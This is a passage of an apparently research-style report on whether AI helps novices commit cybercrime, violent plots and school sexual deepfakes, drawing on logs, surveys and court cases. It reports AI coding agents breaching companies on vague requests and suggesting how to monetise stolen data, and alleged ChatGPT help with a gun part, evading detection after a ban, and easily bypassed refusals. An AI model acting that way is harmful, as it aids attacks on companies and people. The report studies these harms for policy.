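In June 2026, OALABS Research published a much more detailed record of an amateur at work, *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*. The attacker had broken into a server and installed coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI on it. The server's owner discovered the intrusion, copied the attacker's files and passed them to OALABS. The files contained more than 1,000 agent sessions and evidence of break-ins at at least 14 companies.

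The attacker often gave only vague instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies*. Claude looked for exposed systems, identified possible weaknesses, wrote the code to exploit them and collected the data. RAND's retest had shown that an agent could do similar work on practice systems, but not whether it would attack a real company on request. These logs show that Claude Opus 4.5, a slightly older model than those in the retest, did so.

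Safeguards rarely interrupted the attacker's work. The logs contain ten policy blocks, fewer than one per 100 sessions. Nine came from Claude and one from OpenAI's agent. Most occurred when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data. The agents eventually suggested several ways to do so, but nothing in the logs confirms that the attacker earned anything.

The attacker carelessly asked Claude to edit a résumé containing his full name and later revealed his home internet address. From these and other clues, the researchers inferred that he was a young man in Addis Ababa, but no court has tested this.

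He may not have been a complete beginner, however. He had taken over a software developer's copy of Claude, and his files contained other stolen copies, so he seems to have known how to hijack other people's AI tools, though AI may have helped him do that too. The agent still probably supplied most of the skill behind the break-ins.

### Why full logs are better evidence

A police summary may reduce months of activity to the statement that a suspect "used ChatGPT". That could mean the chatbot corrected one line of code, translated a finished program into another language or wrote the whole program. A full log shows who proposed each step, who wrote each piece of code and what happened when the code failed. In the Bandai Channel case, a log could show whether the boy's first version worked before he asked for help.

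Logs of attackers' AI use don't show what would have happened without AI. Short instructions in the logs don't prove that a user lacks expertise, because an expert in a hurry may write them too. The user's questions and mistakes are better evidence of skill. Logs probably over-represent careless attackers, as police cases do, because researchers usually find logs that an attacker left exposed.

Cisco Talos, a security research group, published an analysis of many such logs in August 2026. One came from a person building software to knock websites offline by flooding them with traffic. The person's questions showed little understanding of programming or of how the software worked, so this is a fairly clear case of AI giving someone an ability they lacked. The person seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs. The model's replies raised more objections as the purpose became obvious,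 but it had already produced the basic software. Talos says the person could move on to paid attacks but does not report any.

Another log records a bulk-mail operator who relied on AI to build and run a system that tested huge lists of old email addresses by sending messages to them. Talos judged the operator to be experienced in mass mailing but weak at software development. The system's messages failed a standard authentication check throughout the recorded period, and much of the AI's work was repairing faults it had introduced. AI greatly extended what this person could do, but it built on expertise that a real beginner would lack, so the label "unskilled" can be misleading.

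Across all the logs, Talos found that prior skill largely determined what people achieved. Novices produced malware that worked but did little, and they could rarely improve it. Skilled users built far more capable systems. A security executive argues in Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, by contrast, that novices gain the more noticeable advantage because they start from nothing. Both claims can be true if novices gain more in relative terms and experts more in absolute terms.

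Many AI-assisted attacks provide no evidence about novices. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* describes a ransomware attack in which one hacker used AI agents for most of the work. A specialist at Sysdig, the company that analysed the attack, said that someone with no ransomware skills "could potentially" do the same, but Sysdig did not show that this hacker was unskilled. The attack also had basic flaws. The AI may have made up the payment address, and the victim's data could not be recovered, so paying the ransom might have helped neither the hacker nor the victim.

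### Teenage hackers before chatbots

Teenagers were carrying out serious cyberattacks long before AI chatbots were available to help them. In 2015, the UK's National Crime Agency put the average age of cybercrime suspects at 17, according to techyes' *Average age of cyber crime suspects in the UK falls to 17* (2015). NTT Security Japan describes an Australian teenager who downloaded 90 gigabytes of Apple's internal files, a case that became public in 2018.

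The best-known example is Lapsus$, a group made up partly of teenagers that broke into companies including Microsoft and Nvidia. New America's *The Rise of Youth Cybercrime* describes one member, Arion Kurtaj, who started hacking at 11. At 18, he received an indefinite hospital order for crimes including an attack on the games company Rockstar that cost it $5 million. That attack took place in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Lapsus$ relied heavily on tricking people into giving it access, and Kurtaj already had years of practice.

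Other teenagers paid services to attack websites for them. British and American authorities took action against one such service in 2023. NTT Security Japan says that many of the service's roughly 3,800 users were minors who treated the attacks like a game. For someone who only wants to knock a website offline, a chatbot may add little to what such a service already offers.

New America argues that AI has lowered the technical barriers to cybercrime and is fuelling it among young people. But it gives AI no role in its three main recent examples: the groups Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider, and an 18-year-old in India who used publicly available attack software. It also acknowledges that there is little research on AI's role in the more technical offences. Its evidence on recruitment is stronger. Teenagers often enter cybercrime through gaming and chat groups, where other members give them small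 tasks and then harder ones. A chatbot can help with those tasks, but it doesn't replace the group. New America says that a wish to belong is a main motive in 55% to 75% of cases.

### Have arrests of young people risen?

If chatbots had helped many teenagers become hackers, arrests might have risen faster after 2022. Figures from Japan's National Police Agency allow a rough check. The agency counts people arrested or referred to prosecutors for unauthorised computer access, and gives a separate total for those under 20, which includes 18- and 19-year-olds as well as minors.

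| Year | Under 20 | All ages | Share under 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 55 | 234 | 23.5% |
| 2020 | 48 | 230 | 20.9% |
| 2021 | 60 | 235 | 25.5% |
| 2022 | 68 | 257 | 26.5% |
| 2023 | 73 | 259 | 28.2% |
| 2024 | 72 | 259 | 27.8% |
| 2025 (provisional) | 81 | 248 | 32.7% |

The number of young suspects has risen, but the increase began before ChatGPT was released. Police recorded 20 more suspects in 2022 than in 2020, and 13 more in 2025 than in 2022. A straight line fitted to the figures for 2019 to 2022 predicts about 81 suspects in 2025, which matches the actual number. Four years are too few for a reliable forecast, but the figures show no sign of a break in the trend.

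The number of young suspects rose from 72 in 2024 to 81 in 2025. Junior high and high school pupils accounted for 56 of the 2024 suspects, according to Miyagi Prefectural Police's *STOP⚠不正アクセスは他人事じゃない* (2025), and for 58 of the 2025 suspects, calculated from percentages. Most of the increase therefore came from university students, other students and young people who had left school.

Youth crime in Japan rose much faster overall than unauthorised access did. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of under-20s whom police caught for offences under the criminal code, such as theft and assault, rose by 64%, from 14,887 to 24,416, while the number caught for unauthorised access rose by 19%. Whatever is driving the overall increase could easily explain the rise in unauthorised access too.

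AI could still have an effect that these figures don't show. Most of the offences require little skill. Aichi Prefectural Police's *不正アクセス行為者の実態* (2024) reports that 55% of suspects in their teens and twenties in 2023 had exploited weak or badly protected passwords, and that most had targeted social media accounts. A teenager who guesses a friend's password counts the same as one who takes millions of customer records, so a small rise in serious attacks would barely change the total.

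Arrest records also cover only the offenders whom police catch. According to MLex's *Japan reports 34% jump in data breaches in 2025* (2026), reported cases of unauthorised access in Japan rose by 34% in 2025, to 7,190, while the number of suspects fell from 259 to 248. Most of the reported cases involved bank or share-trading accounts. Nobody knows how many of the uncaught offenders were teenagers or had used AI.

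## Violent plots in which a chatbot was used

Violent plots are much rarer than computer crimes and attract far more attention, so researchers can try to list every known plot in which a chatbot played a part. *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI*, published in October 2026 by the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT) in The Hague, examines twelve such plots in Europe and North America. ICCT looked for cases in which AI may have helped someone prepare an attack, and excluded the widespread use of AI to make propaganda. It identified at least eleven plots since the beginning of 2025, so the twelfth is presumably older.

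ICCT's eleven recent plots are few compared with all the extremist violence in the same regions. *EU warns of a chilling new terror menace 25 years after 9/11* (Cook, 2026) says EU countries reported 45 terrorist attacks in 2025, about half of which failed or were stopped by the authorities. About a third of the people arrested there on suspicion of terrorist links were under 18. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) counts 74 attacks and disrupted plots in the United States that year. Even if all eleven of ICCT's plots had taken place in these countries in 2025, they would make up about 9% of the total. The comparison is rough because ISD also includes violence that grew out of personal grievances.

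The true share of plotters who used a chatbot is probably much higher, because chatbots are so widely used. Investigators may not look for such use or may keep it secret until a trial, so ICCT's list mainly covers cases in which someone has disclosed chatbot use that seemed relevant. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) describes a rise in cases, but that rise may partly reflect wider AI use and closer attention from police.

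### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed her mother and 11-year-old brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five children and an educational assistant at the local secondary school and wounded 27 people before killing herself. She had talked to ChatGPT for more than a year, according to *Canadian school shooter explored violent fantasies with ChatGPT and got little pushback* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News. She was 17 when the violent conversations began in December 2024, and she still used the chatbot after turning 18.

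Survivors, victims' relatives and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI. By September, the case against the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had grown to 37 claims (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). OpenAI then tried and failed to keep the attacker's chat logs secret (Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret*). On 8 December, the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that quotes from the logs. The plaintiffs chose the quotations, and no court has decided whether ChatGPT contributed to the attack.

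The Tumbler Ridge attacker allegedly exchanged 29,000 messages with ChatGPT and repeatedly had it write stories in which she was the killer. One was about a mass shooting in a shopping mall, according to Canadian Press' *ChatGPT wrote violent stories for Tumbler Ridge shooter, lawsuit alleges* (2026). CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* reports that she had played out the attack scenario dozens of times in the chats. ChatGPT also wrote a fake news story and an encyclopaedia entry based on her wish to kill.

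The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT gave her advice on firearms and helped her fix a problem with a homemade gun part that she appears to have used in the attack (ABC News' *ChatGPT helped school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026)). They also say that on the day of the shooting it answered a question about the timing of school shootings, and that other replies encouraged her more directly, such as by telling her that killing a certain number of people would make her infamous.

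### The ban and the decision not to tell police

OpenAI banned the suspect's account in June 2025, eight months before the shooting, but did not tell police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". In a letter to Canada's AI minister after the shooting, the company said that its automated system had detected the account and that staff had then reviewed it. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported the ban less than two weeks after the attack.

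According to the complaint, the conversations that alarmed OpenAI's staff included the attacker's outline of an idea for bombing a shopping centre and her statement that she wanted to kill more people than the Oklahoma City bomber, who killed 168. It says that employees trained to spot security threats recommended reporting her to Canadian police, but the company did not do so. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI wanted to avoid handing over logs that would expose it to lawsuits, though nobody has proved that this was its motive. They also say that she had told ChatGPT she was a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, which would have given police a lead.

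According to the plaintiffs, she signed in to a different ChatGPT account two days after the ban and mentioned that she had been banned, and the chatbot advised her on how to avoid detection in future. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that she created this account after the ban, but the plaintiffs say it was already more than a year old. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI would have had to find her other existing accounts, as well as block new registrations, to keep her off ChatGPT.

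OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote selectively. It told the court that none of her messages mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs, and that the full record of one quoted conversation shows ChatGPT refusing to engage and urging her to get help. By OpenAI's count, ChatGPT rejected her prompts more than 1,800 times and sent 500 messages recommending professional help.

The refusals come to about 6% of the 29,000 messages, but this does not settle the dispute, because many of the messages may have been harmless and nobody has published how many ChatGPT should have refused. The plaintiffs also say that she could easily get past a refusal, which is consistent with what auditors found when they kept trying. If she could do so in seconds, even frequent refusals would have offered little protection.

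Altman apologised in April for the failure to alert police. OpenAI has since changed its rules, and The Logic quotes the company as saying it would refer the same account to law enforcement today. In March, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reconsider every message it had flagged in the previous year (Osman, 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

The danger this user posed is easier to see in hindsight. Readers could judge the decision more fairly if they knew how many similar accounts the reviewers saw that summer, and how many of those users ever hurt anyone. But when a user describes a mass killing, gives a target number of casualties and names her home town, the case for calling the police is unusually strong, even if she sets no date.

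The logs are stronger evidence of encouragement than of uplift. The attacker told ChatGPT that she had a large collection of guns, and shooting unarmed people at close range takes little expertise. Help with the gun part could have increased the number of victims, but the public evidence does not show whether it did. A person may also have encouraged her. US prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy, alleging that she chatted with the attacker for months, gave her advice and agreed to livestream the attack. If a court accepts this, it will be even harder to work out how much the chatbot's replies mattered.

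### Six other cases

The evidence in the other cases is much thinner, and in several of them it amounts to one sentence from an official.

In January 2025, a man blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel and killed himself. Police said he had asked ChatGPT for information while preparing the explosion. The Counter Extremism Project's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism* calls this the first known criminal use of ChatGPT on such a scale in the United States. The man had US special forces training, so he was not a novice with weapons.

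A 25-year-old man died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025. Federal investigators said in a criminal complaint against an alleged accomplice that the bomber had used an AI chat program to research explosives. They accused the other man of supplying materials.

In the same month, a 16-year-old boy stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, says he used generative AI to draft his manifesto and prepare for the attack. According to Cook, the boy wrote that he wanted to do something "significant" and "exciting" and gave no political motive.

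GNET also describes the June 2025 arrest of a person who had thrown a homemade explosive device onto subway tracks in New York. The suspect claimed to have "used AI" to help make it. A suspect may say this to shift the blame, and we cannot tell from the claim whether the AI's advice was any good.

Two cases from August 2026 involve teenagers who have not been convicted. In one, Montreal police arrested a teenager on suspicion of planning a school attack with an extremist motive. ICCT quotes the police as saying the teenager "is alleged to have used artificial intelligence" in the potential planning, but they have disclosed few details.

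In Acton, Massachusetts, prosecutors charged a 17-year-old boy with murdering his mother and 14-year-old brother. The district attorney said the boy had used ChatGPT to look for "theoretical ideas or fantasy stories" about the killing of his family (CNN's *Teen charged with murder of mother and brother used ChatGPT* (2026)). The court entered a plea of not guilty. The boy's father told police that his son had had behaviour problems over the past year and that the family had hidden knives from him.

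### How the plotters used chatbots

The table sorts the reported uses into four kinds. Several of the entries are allegations that no court has tested.

| Case | Age | Technical information | Target research | Writing | Rehearsal or encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas | Adult | Yes | – | – | – |
| Palm Springs | 25 | Yes | – | – | – |
| New York subway | Adult | Suspect's claim | – | – | – |
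| Pirkkala | 16 | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | – |
| Tumbler Ridge | 17 to 18 | Alleged | Alleged, on timing only | Alleged | Alleged |
| Acton | 17 | – | – | – | Alleged |
| Montreal | Teenager | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The most common use of chatbots was to get technical information, in four of the seven cases. In another example, an al-Qaeda-aligned group in India reportedly used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025 (McElroy 2026, in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*). Chatbots were used for writing in two cases, for rehearsal in two, and for target research in at most one. Target research may be rare because attackers often choose places they already know, such as their own school.

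The adults and the teenagers seem to have used chatbots differently. All three adults reportedly wanted technical information, while all three teenagers whose use is known had the chatbot write a manifesto or violent stories. Seven cases are far too few to establish a pattern, and the adults' cases all involved explosives, a subject likely to prompt technical questions.

Rehearsal is also easy to miss. If police find a question about explosives on a suspect's phone, they have an obvious reason to mention it, but months of violent fiction may become public only if someone publishes the logs. In Tumbler Ridge, the one case with extensive public logs, the stories feature far more prominently than the practical advice. Chat messages also came out in an older British case, when prosecutors read out a chatbot "girlfriend's" approving responses to a man's plan to kill Queen Elizabeth. He had broken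 into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### Has AI made attackers more capable?

Some terrorism researchers think the danger is overstated. They argue that generative AI lets attackers do familiar work faster but gives them little they could not get before. Anyone with a laptop could already look up weapons or study a building through online maps and photographs. A chatbot can gather this material more quickly, but it may add mistakes that a beginner will not notice, and it leaves a record that investigators can find. Chemical and biological weapons still require skills that few people have. The researchers also point out that governments spent years warning about terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, and later about terrorist cyberattacks, while actual attackers were using knives and vehicles.

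Broekaert and Clarke, who have studied innovation by the Islamic State group, describe a theory that violent extremists adopt technologies that are cheap, easy to use, easy to hide and on general sale. This helps explain the use of knives and vehicles. If the theory is right, extremists can be expected to use chatbots too, since chatbots fit most of this description. Widespread use would therefore not show that chatbots make attacks more effective.

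European security services have not reported a fundamental change in the threat either. Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues (2026), in *In Their Eyes*, reviewed 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and found the threat "persistent rather than fundamentally transformed". But most of the reports came out in 2025, so they offer little evidence on the most recent cases. Subrahmanian (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, also expects no overnight change, but thinks AI will lower the barriers to propaganda, recruitment and planning.

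The cases mostly support the sceptics. Stabbings and shootings need little technical knowledge. The Las Vegas attacker had military training, and the Palm Springs bomber allegedly relied on another person for materials. As far as is publicly known, none of the seven plots involved a new type of weapon. Too little is known about the New York and Montreal cases to say whether AI helped at all.

Counts of attacks are a less useful test of AI's effect. In the EU, attacks fell from 58 in 2024 to 45 in 2025, according to ASIS International, while ISD's count for the United States rose from 58 to 74. Chatbots were available in both places, so something else must explain at least part of the difference, and a small effect of AI would not show up in counts like these.

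The best evidence against the view that jihadist groups have little practical use for chatbots comes from Nigeria, though it concerns organised fighters rather than isolated beginners. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed former members of Boko Haram and its offshoot, Islamic State West Africa Province. They described special units and internal training for using AI, and said it had helped them plan attacks and fix problems with weapons (ADF Magazine). Fixing problems goes beyond looking up facts, and the planning trials in biology did not measure it.

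But former members' memories cannot show how much more effective the group became, and Juelich herself says that its use of AI "remains conventional". The Decoder recounts one disastrous attempt, in which fighters used AI to learn to jump over trenches on motorcycles, as they had seen in a film. Eight made the jump, and eighteen died in training.

The sceptics' distinction between efficiency and capability is weakest for beginners. A chatbot saves an experienced bomb-maker some time, but its patient answers may keep a teenager going who would otherwise have given up after a few evenings of confusing search results. In that case, there would have been no plot without the chatbot. RAND's first hacking trial found hints of this kind of help with getting started. None of the public cases shows it clearly, but case files would rarely record that someone would otherwise have given up.

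In *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), an article by the German broadcaster DW, the researcher Rueben Dass compares chatbots with "virtual planners", extremists who coached attackers over the internet. A human planner can guide only a few people at a time and may turn out to be an undercover officer. A chatbot is available to anyone at any hour, but it often refuses to help, and the company that runs it may be monitoring the conversation.

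The sceptical argument deals less well with encouragement than with capability. Sceptics say that people usually become violent through relationships with other people, so a chatbot is unlikely to radicalise someone by itself. The conspiracy charge in the Tumbler Ridge case fits this view, but the attacker there was apparently using ChatGPT to develop fantasies she already had. Earlier school attackers filled diaries with similar material. Unlike a diary, a chatbot replies, and nobody has shown whether the replies make an attack more likely, make no difference or even give some people an outlet. To find out, researchers would need to compare attackers with people who had similar conversations and never hurt anyone, and only the AI companies have the records to do that.

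## Sexual deepfakes made by school pupils

A deepfake is a realistic fake image, video or recording of a real person. Software can turn an ordinary photograph of a classmate into a sexual one, so pupils don't need the knowledge or practical skill that most novices in the laboratory and hacking trials lacked.

Some pupils made sexual fakes before this software existed. *Sexualized Deepfakes in UK Schools* (Ringrose, Horeck and Rodda, 2026) cites earlier research on boys who harassed other pupils with cut-and-pasted images. But making a convincing fake used to take skill with editing software, which most pupils lacked. One principal told the researchers that people overestimate young people's technical ability, then described several cases at his own school. The newer software requires so little ability that both observations can be true.

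The software also greatly increases the number of possible victims, because it needs only an ordinary photograph, and almost every teenager appears in some. A pupil can leak a real nude picture only if one exists, and in a US survey by Thorn, a non-profit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, only 11% of teenagers said they had ever shared a nude picture of themselves.

### Makers, victims and pupils who have heard of a case

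The same Thorn survey, *Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), provides some of the best recent figures on makers and victims. Thorn surveyed 1,003 minors from an opt-in panel in November and December 2025, with their parents' consent. Only the 657 teenagers aged 13 to 17 answered the questions about deepfakes. Of these, 2% said they had used technology to create deepfake nudes of someone else, and 4% said that, to the best of their knowledge, someone had made deepfake nudes of them. A further question found that 7% had seen a deepfake nude of another minor, while 13% were not sure whether they had.

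The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17, so 2% would be about 400,000 makers. But the 2% is only about 13 respondents, and a few careless or joking answers could make up much of it. Some makers may also have answered no out of shame or fear of punishment. The question covers images of anyone, so some of the 13 may have made pictures of a celebrity rather than a classmate.

The results by sex are also a reason for caution, because they are the opposite of the pattern in the known school cases. Boys were more likely than girls to say they were victims (5% against 2%), and girls were more likely to say they had made an image (3% against 1%). With so few positive answers, these differences may be due to chance.

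Many more pupils have heard of a case than have been involved in one. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US digital rights non-profit, surveyed 1,030 pupils in grades 9 to 12 and 806 teachers between June and August 2025. CDT's *Hand in Hand* reports that 12% of pupils and 8% of teachers had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone associated with their school in the 2024–25 school year, down from 15% and 11% the year before. More pupils (26%) had heard of a real intimate image being passed around without consent.

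In CDT's data for 2023–24, 40% of pupils had heard of a deepfake of any kind, including ones with no sexual content, and 15% had heard of a sexual deepfake (CDT, 2024). 404 Media's *Schools Are Failing to Protect Students From Non-Consensual Deepfakes, Report Shows* wrongly gives the 40% figure for explicit deepfakes.

The broadest international estimate comes from a project by UNICEF, the UN children's agency, with INTERPOL and ECPAT International, a network that campaigns against child sexual exploitation. UNICEF's *‘Deepfake abuse is abuse’* describes nationally representative household surveys in 11 countries, with about 1,000 internet-using children aged 12 to 17, presumably in each country. UNICEF USA reports that at least 1.2 million children had their images turned into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year, and that the rate reached 1 in 25 in some countries. The 1.2 million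 is extrapolated from the children interviewed to the whole population, and it does not measure how many of the makers were other children.

| What respondents reported | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing of a case linked to their school in the past school year | CDT, grades 9 to 12 | 12% |
| Seeing a deepfake nude of another minor | Thorn, ages 13 to 17 | 7% |
| Being a victim at any time | Thorn, ages 13 to 17 | 4% |
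| Being a victim in the past year | UNICEF, ages 12 to 17 | Up to 4% in some countries |
| Ever making one of someone else | Thorn, ages 13 to 17 | 2% |

Questions about other people's behaviour give higher figures partly because many pupils can know about the same case. If two boys make sexual deepfakes of dozens of girls, hundreds of pupils at the school can truthfully say they have heard of a case. In 2023, 11% of minors believed that friends or classmates had made such images (Thorn, *Deepfake nudes and young people*). In a later survey, one in eight teenagers said they knew a victim (Thorn, *1 in 8 Teens Know Someone Targeted by Deepfake Nudes*, 2025).

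Ringrose and colleagues cite an English survey in which 13% of teenagers had "experienced" nude deepfakes. The figure is hard to interpret because "experienced" could cover anything from being a victim to seeing a picture on someone's phone.

### A survey with much higher figures

One peer-reviewed survey of 557 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in January 2025, suggests that the problem is many times larger (Steel 2026, *Prevalence of generative artificial intelligence sexualized image usage by adolescents*). Of the respondents, 55.3% said they had used AI to make at least one nude image, and 36.3% said someone had made such an image of them without their consent.

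The first figure covers images that teenagers made of themselves, so it can't be compared with Thorn's 2%. The second should be roughly comparable with Thorn's 4%, yet it is nine times as high.

The sample may explain much of the gap. Steel showed the questions to 9,098 parents, and only 967 (about 11%) agreed to let their child take part. Those families may differ greatly from the rest. Of the 936 young people who then agreed to continue, 264 were outside the target age range, even though the panel company had selected them as suitable, so it is doubtful that all the remaining respondents were really teenagers. The answers also hardly varied with age or with whether a parent was in the room, which is surprising for a sensitive subject. Thorn's figures are more believable, although its panel was not a random sample either.

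### What hotlines count

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the main US tipline for suspected child sexual abuse material. Its *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 reports linked to generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Most of the 2025 total has nothing to do with people making fake images. Amazon's AI division submitted 1.1 million of the reports, none of which contained information investigators could act on. Pfefferkorn's *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* explains that Amazon automatically scanned data it planned to use for training AI and reported apparent matches with known abuse images. The reporting form had a single checkbox for generative AI, so a real photograph found in training data counted the same as a newly made fake. Amazon said none of its reports involved AI-generated material. It had also set its scanner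 to flag doubtful matches, so many of the files may not have shown abuse.

Only about 7,000 of the remaining reports, or about 0.5% of the total, are listed by NCMEC as users generating or possessing AI-made abuse images. Another 30,000 concern attempts to generate such images from an uploaded file and a text prompt, and 145,000 concern users engaging with or altering an abuse file with AI. For 133,000 more, NCMEC could not tell how AI was used. The breakdown does not give the users' ages. NCMEC says that classmates often make the fake images used in bullying, but it gives no figure.

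British figures are smaller and also show little about who made the material. *Infinite violations AI fuels surge in extreme child abuse imagery report finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and removes child abuse images, identified more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, up 14%. IWF's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026) gives a rise from 193 to 491 reports for the same year. One report can contain many images, so both growth rates can be correct. Neither figure separates pupils' pictures of classmates from material made by adult offenders.

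The IWF also runs Report Remove with the helpline Childline, for under-18s who want nude images of themselves taken down. According to CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, children reported 420 cases of images they believed to be fake in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software rather than AI. These figures are more relevant to schools than NCMEC's total because the reports come from children themselves, but whoever made an image could still be a stranger trying to blackmail the child.

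### Police data on classmates

Japan's police provide the clearest figures on pupils who make sexual deepfakes. In the first half of 2026, they handled 123 cases of sexual deepfakes of children, according to *Child Sexual Deepfakes More than Double in Japan in 1st Half*. In 83 of these cases (67%), the suspects were classmates or other pupils at the victim's school. Only seven cases involved people the victim had met through social media or similar contacts. Most of the victims (79) were at junior high school.

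Asia News Network's *Some minors in Japan using AI to generate sexual images of peers* (2025) describes an elementary school boy who allegedly made a fake nude image of a girl from his sports class and posted it in a group chat.

The 67% may overstate the share of pupils among all makers, because a picture that circulates at school is more likely to reach the victim or a teacher than one a stranger keeps in a private collection. But the number of cases known to the police is probably far below the true number. Japan has about six million junior high and high school pupils. If 4% of them had ever been victims, as in Thorn's US survey, that would be about 240,000 pupils. Even if the true rate in Japan were a tenth of that, the police would know of only a small fraction of the victims.

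The hotline and police figures have risen sharply, while the US surveys show no increase. Thorn's figure for victims fell from 6% in its 2024 survey to 4% in 2025, and CDT's figures fell too. Timing may explain the difference, because the sharp rises came in 2026, after both surveys had ended. Japanese police handled 60 cases in the first half of 2025 and 54 in the second, before the jump to 123 in 2026. Reports to the British service in early 2026 were also roughly double the 2025 half-year average.

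Greater awareness may explain part of the increase in Japan. The police first published figures on child victims in December 2025 and planned to warn pupils about deepfakes at school lectures (*Over Half of Deepfakes with Under-18 Victims Made by Classmates*). Victims who had heard that such deepfakes were a crime may have been more willing to report them.

### Three American school cases

The largest of the three cases occurred at Lancaster Country Day School in Pennsylvania. Bot Mutiny's *Lancaster Country Day School Sued Over AI Deepfake Images of Students* (2026) describes a lawsuit by 13 female students and 18 of their parents. The plaintiffs say two boys made about 350 sexual images of at least 59 girls and that the images spread online. According to the complaint, both boys pleaded guilty in March 2026 to 59 felony counts of sexual abuse of children and criminal conspiracy. Bot Mutiny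 had not confirmed the pleas in court records.

The families are suing the school because it allegedly failed to report or properly investigate an anonymous tip in November 2023. They say the boys continued making images until at least May 2024. If so, a prompt response might have spared many of the girls. The families are also suing the unidentified companies behind the image generators.

AI-generated nude images of pupils spread at a Louisiana middle school in the autumn of 2025. The authorities charged two boys, but by then one of the victims had already been expelled for starting a fight with a boy she accused of making the images (Education Week's *The Rise of Deepfake Cyberbullying Poses a Growing Problem for Schools* (2025)). The outcome of the charges does not appear to be public.

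In the third case, which became public in November 2026, two mothers in Union County, North Carolina, said classmates had made nude images of their daughters, aged 13 and 14, from a softball photo and shared them at school. Focal News' *Union County Mothers Speak Out After AI-Generated Nude Images of Their Daughters* (2026) reports that the boys face juvenile charges. The mothers say the school's and community's response has left the girls isolated.

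### Effects on victims

Research on victims describes harm similar to that from real intimate images. According to Steel's summary of earlier studies, victims can feel afraid in public about who may have seen the images, avoid social media, and feel powerless and dehumanised, with lasting disruption to their lives. Knowing the picture is fake does not prevent this, and other people may believe it is real. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) adds that images can spread beyond the original group of pupils, so the victim may have to deal with them again later.

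Little of this research concerns schoolchildren. Ringrose and colleagues note the lack of academic work on young victims. They interviewed only six teachers and four girls, and their study focuses more on awareness and school policy than on psychological harm. They also cite a Canadian woman whose schoolmate was suspended for a week after making a fake nude of her several years ago. She said the effects lasted beyond her school years.

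Interviews like this can show that some victims suffer badly, but not how many do or for how long. To find out, researchers would need to follow a group of victims over several years and compare them with similar pupils, including victims of leaked real images. School makes the harm harder to escape, because the victim may have to sit in class with the person who made the picture and others who have seen it.

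### Laws on the images and the tools

Making a sexual deepfake of a child was illegal in the United States before recent legislation. Steel notes that federal law bans producing and distributing AI-generated pornographic images of under-18s, whether or not they show a real person. Several states have added their own offences.

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, deals mainly with publication. The Act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images, including deepfakes, of someone without their consent. Social media companies must also remove such images within 48 hours of a verified request (Education Week, 2026). Companies had a year to prepare, and the Federal Trade Commission has been able to enforce the removal rule since May 2026.

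It is too early to judge how enforcement has affected pupils, because Thorn and CDT both collected their latest survey answers before it began. The rule should help victims whose pictures are on public sites. It will do less about copies saved on classmates' phones, and 48 hours is long enough for a picture to reach a whole school.

Britain has gone further by restricting the tools themselves. English law already covered making and possessing indecent images of children, including AI-generated ones. The Youth Justice Legal Centre's commentary *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* says new offences under the Crime and Policing Act 2026 were due to take effect on 29 June. They cover creating sexual deepfakes of adults and possessing AI models that can create child abuse images. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) says the AI model offence also covers making, adapting or supplying an image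 generator for child sexual abuse. In September 2025, the Australian government said it would restrict access to apps that create fake nudes.

If pupils cannot make a convincing fake without the software, a ban that removes the software also removes their ability to make one. Removing information from one source does not have this effect when the same information is in a library. But a seller abroad can ignore the ban, and an app advertised for pictures of adults will usually work on a photograph of a 14-year-old too. The ban's effectiveness in protecting pupils will therefore depend on whether courts apply it to such apps and whether app stores and websites keep them out.

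### Prosecution or education

The laws against child abuse images mainly target adults who sexually exploit children, and some carry severe penalties. Lawmakers and schools disagree about how far to apply these laws when a 13-year-old makes an image of another 13-year-old.

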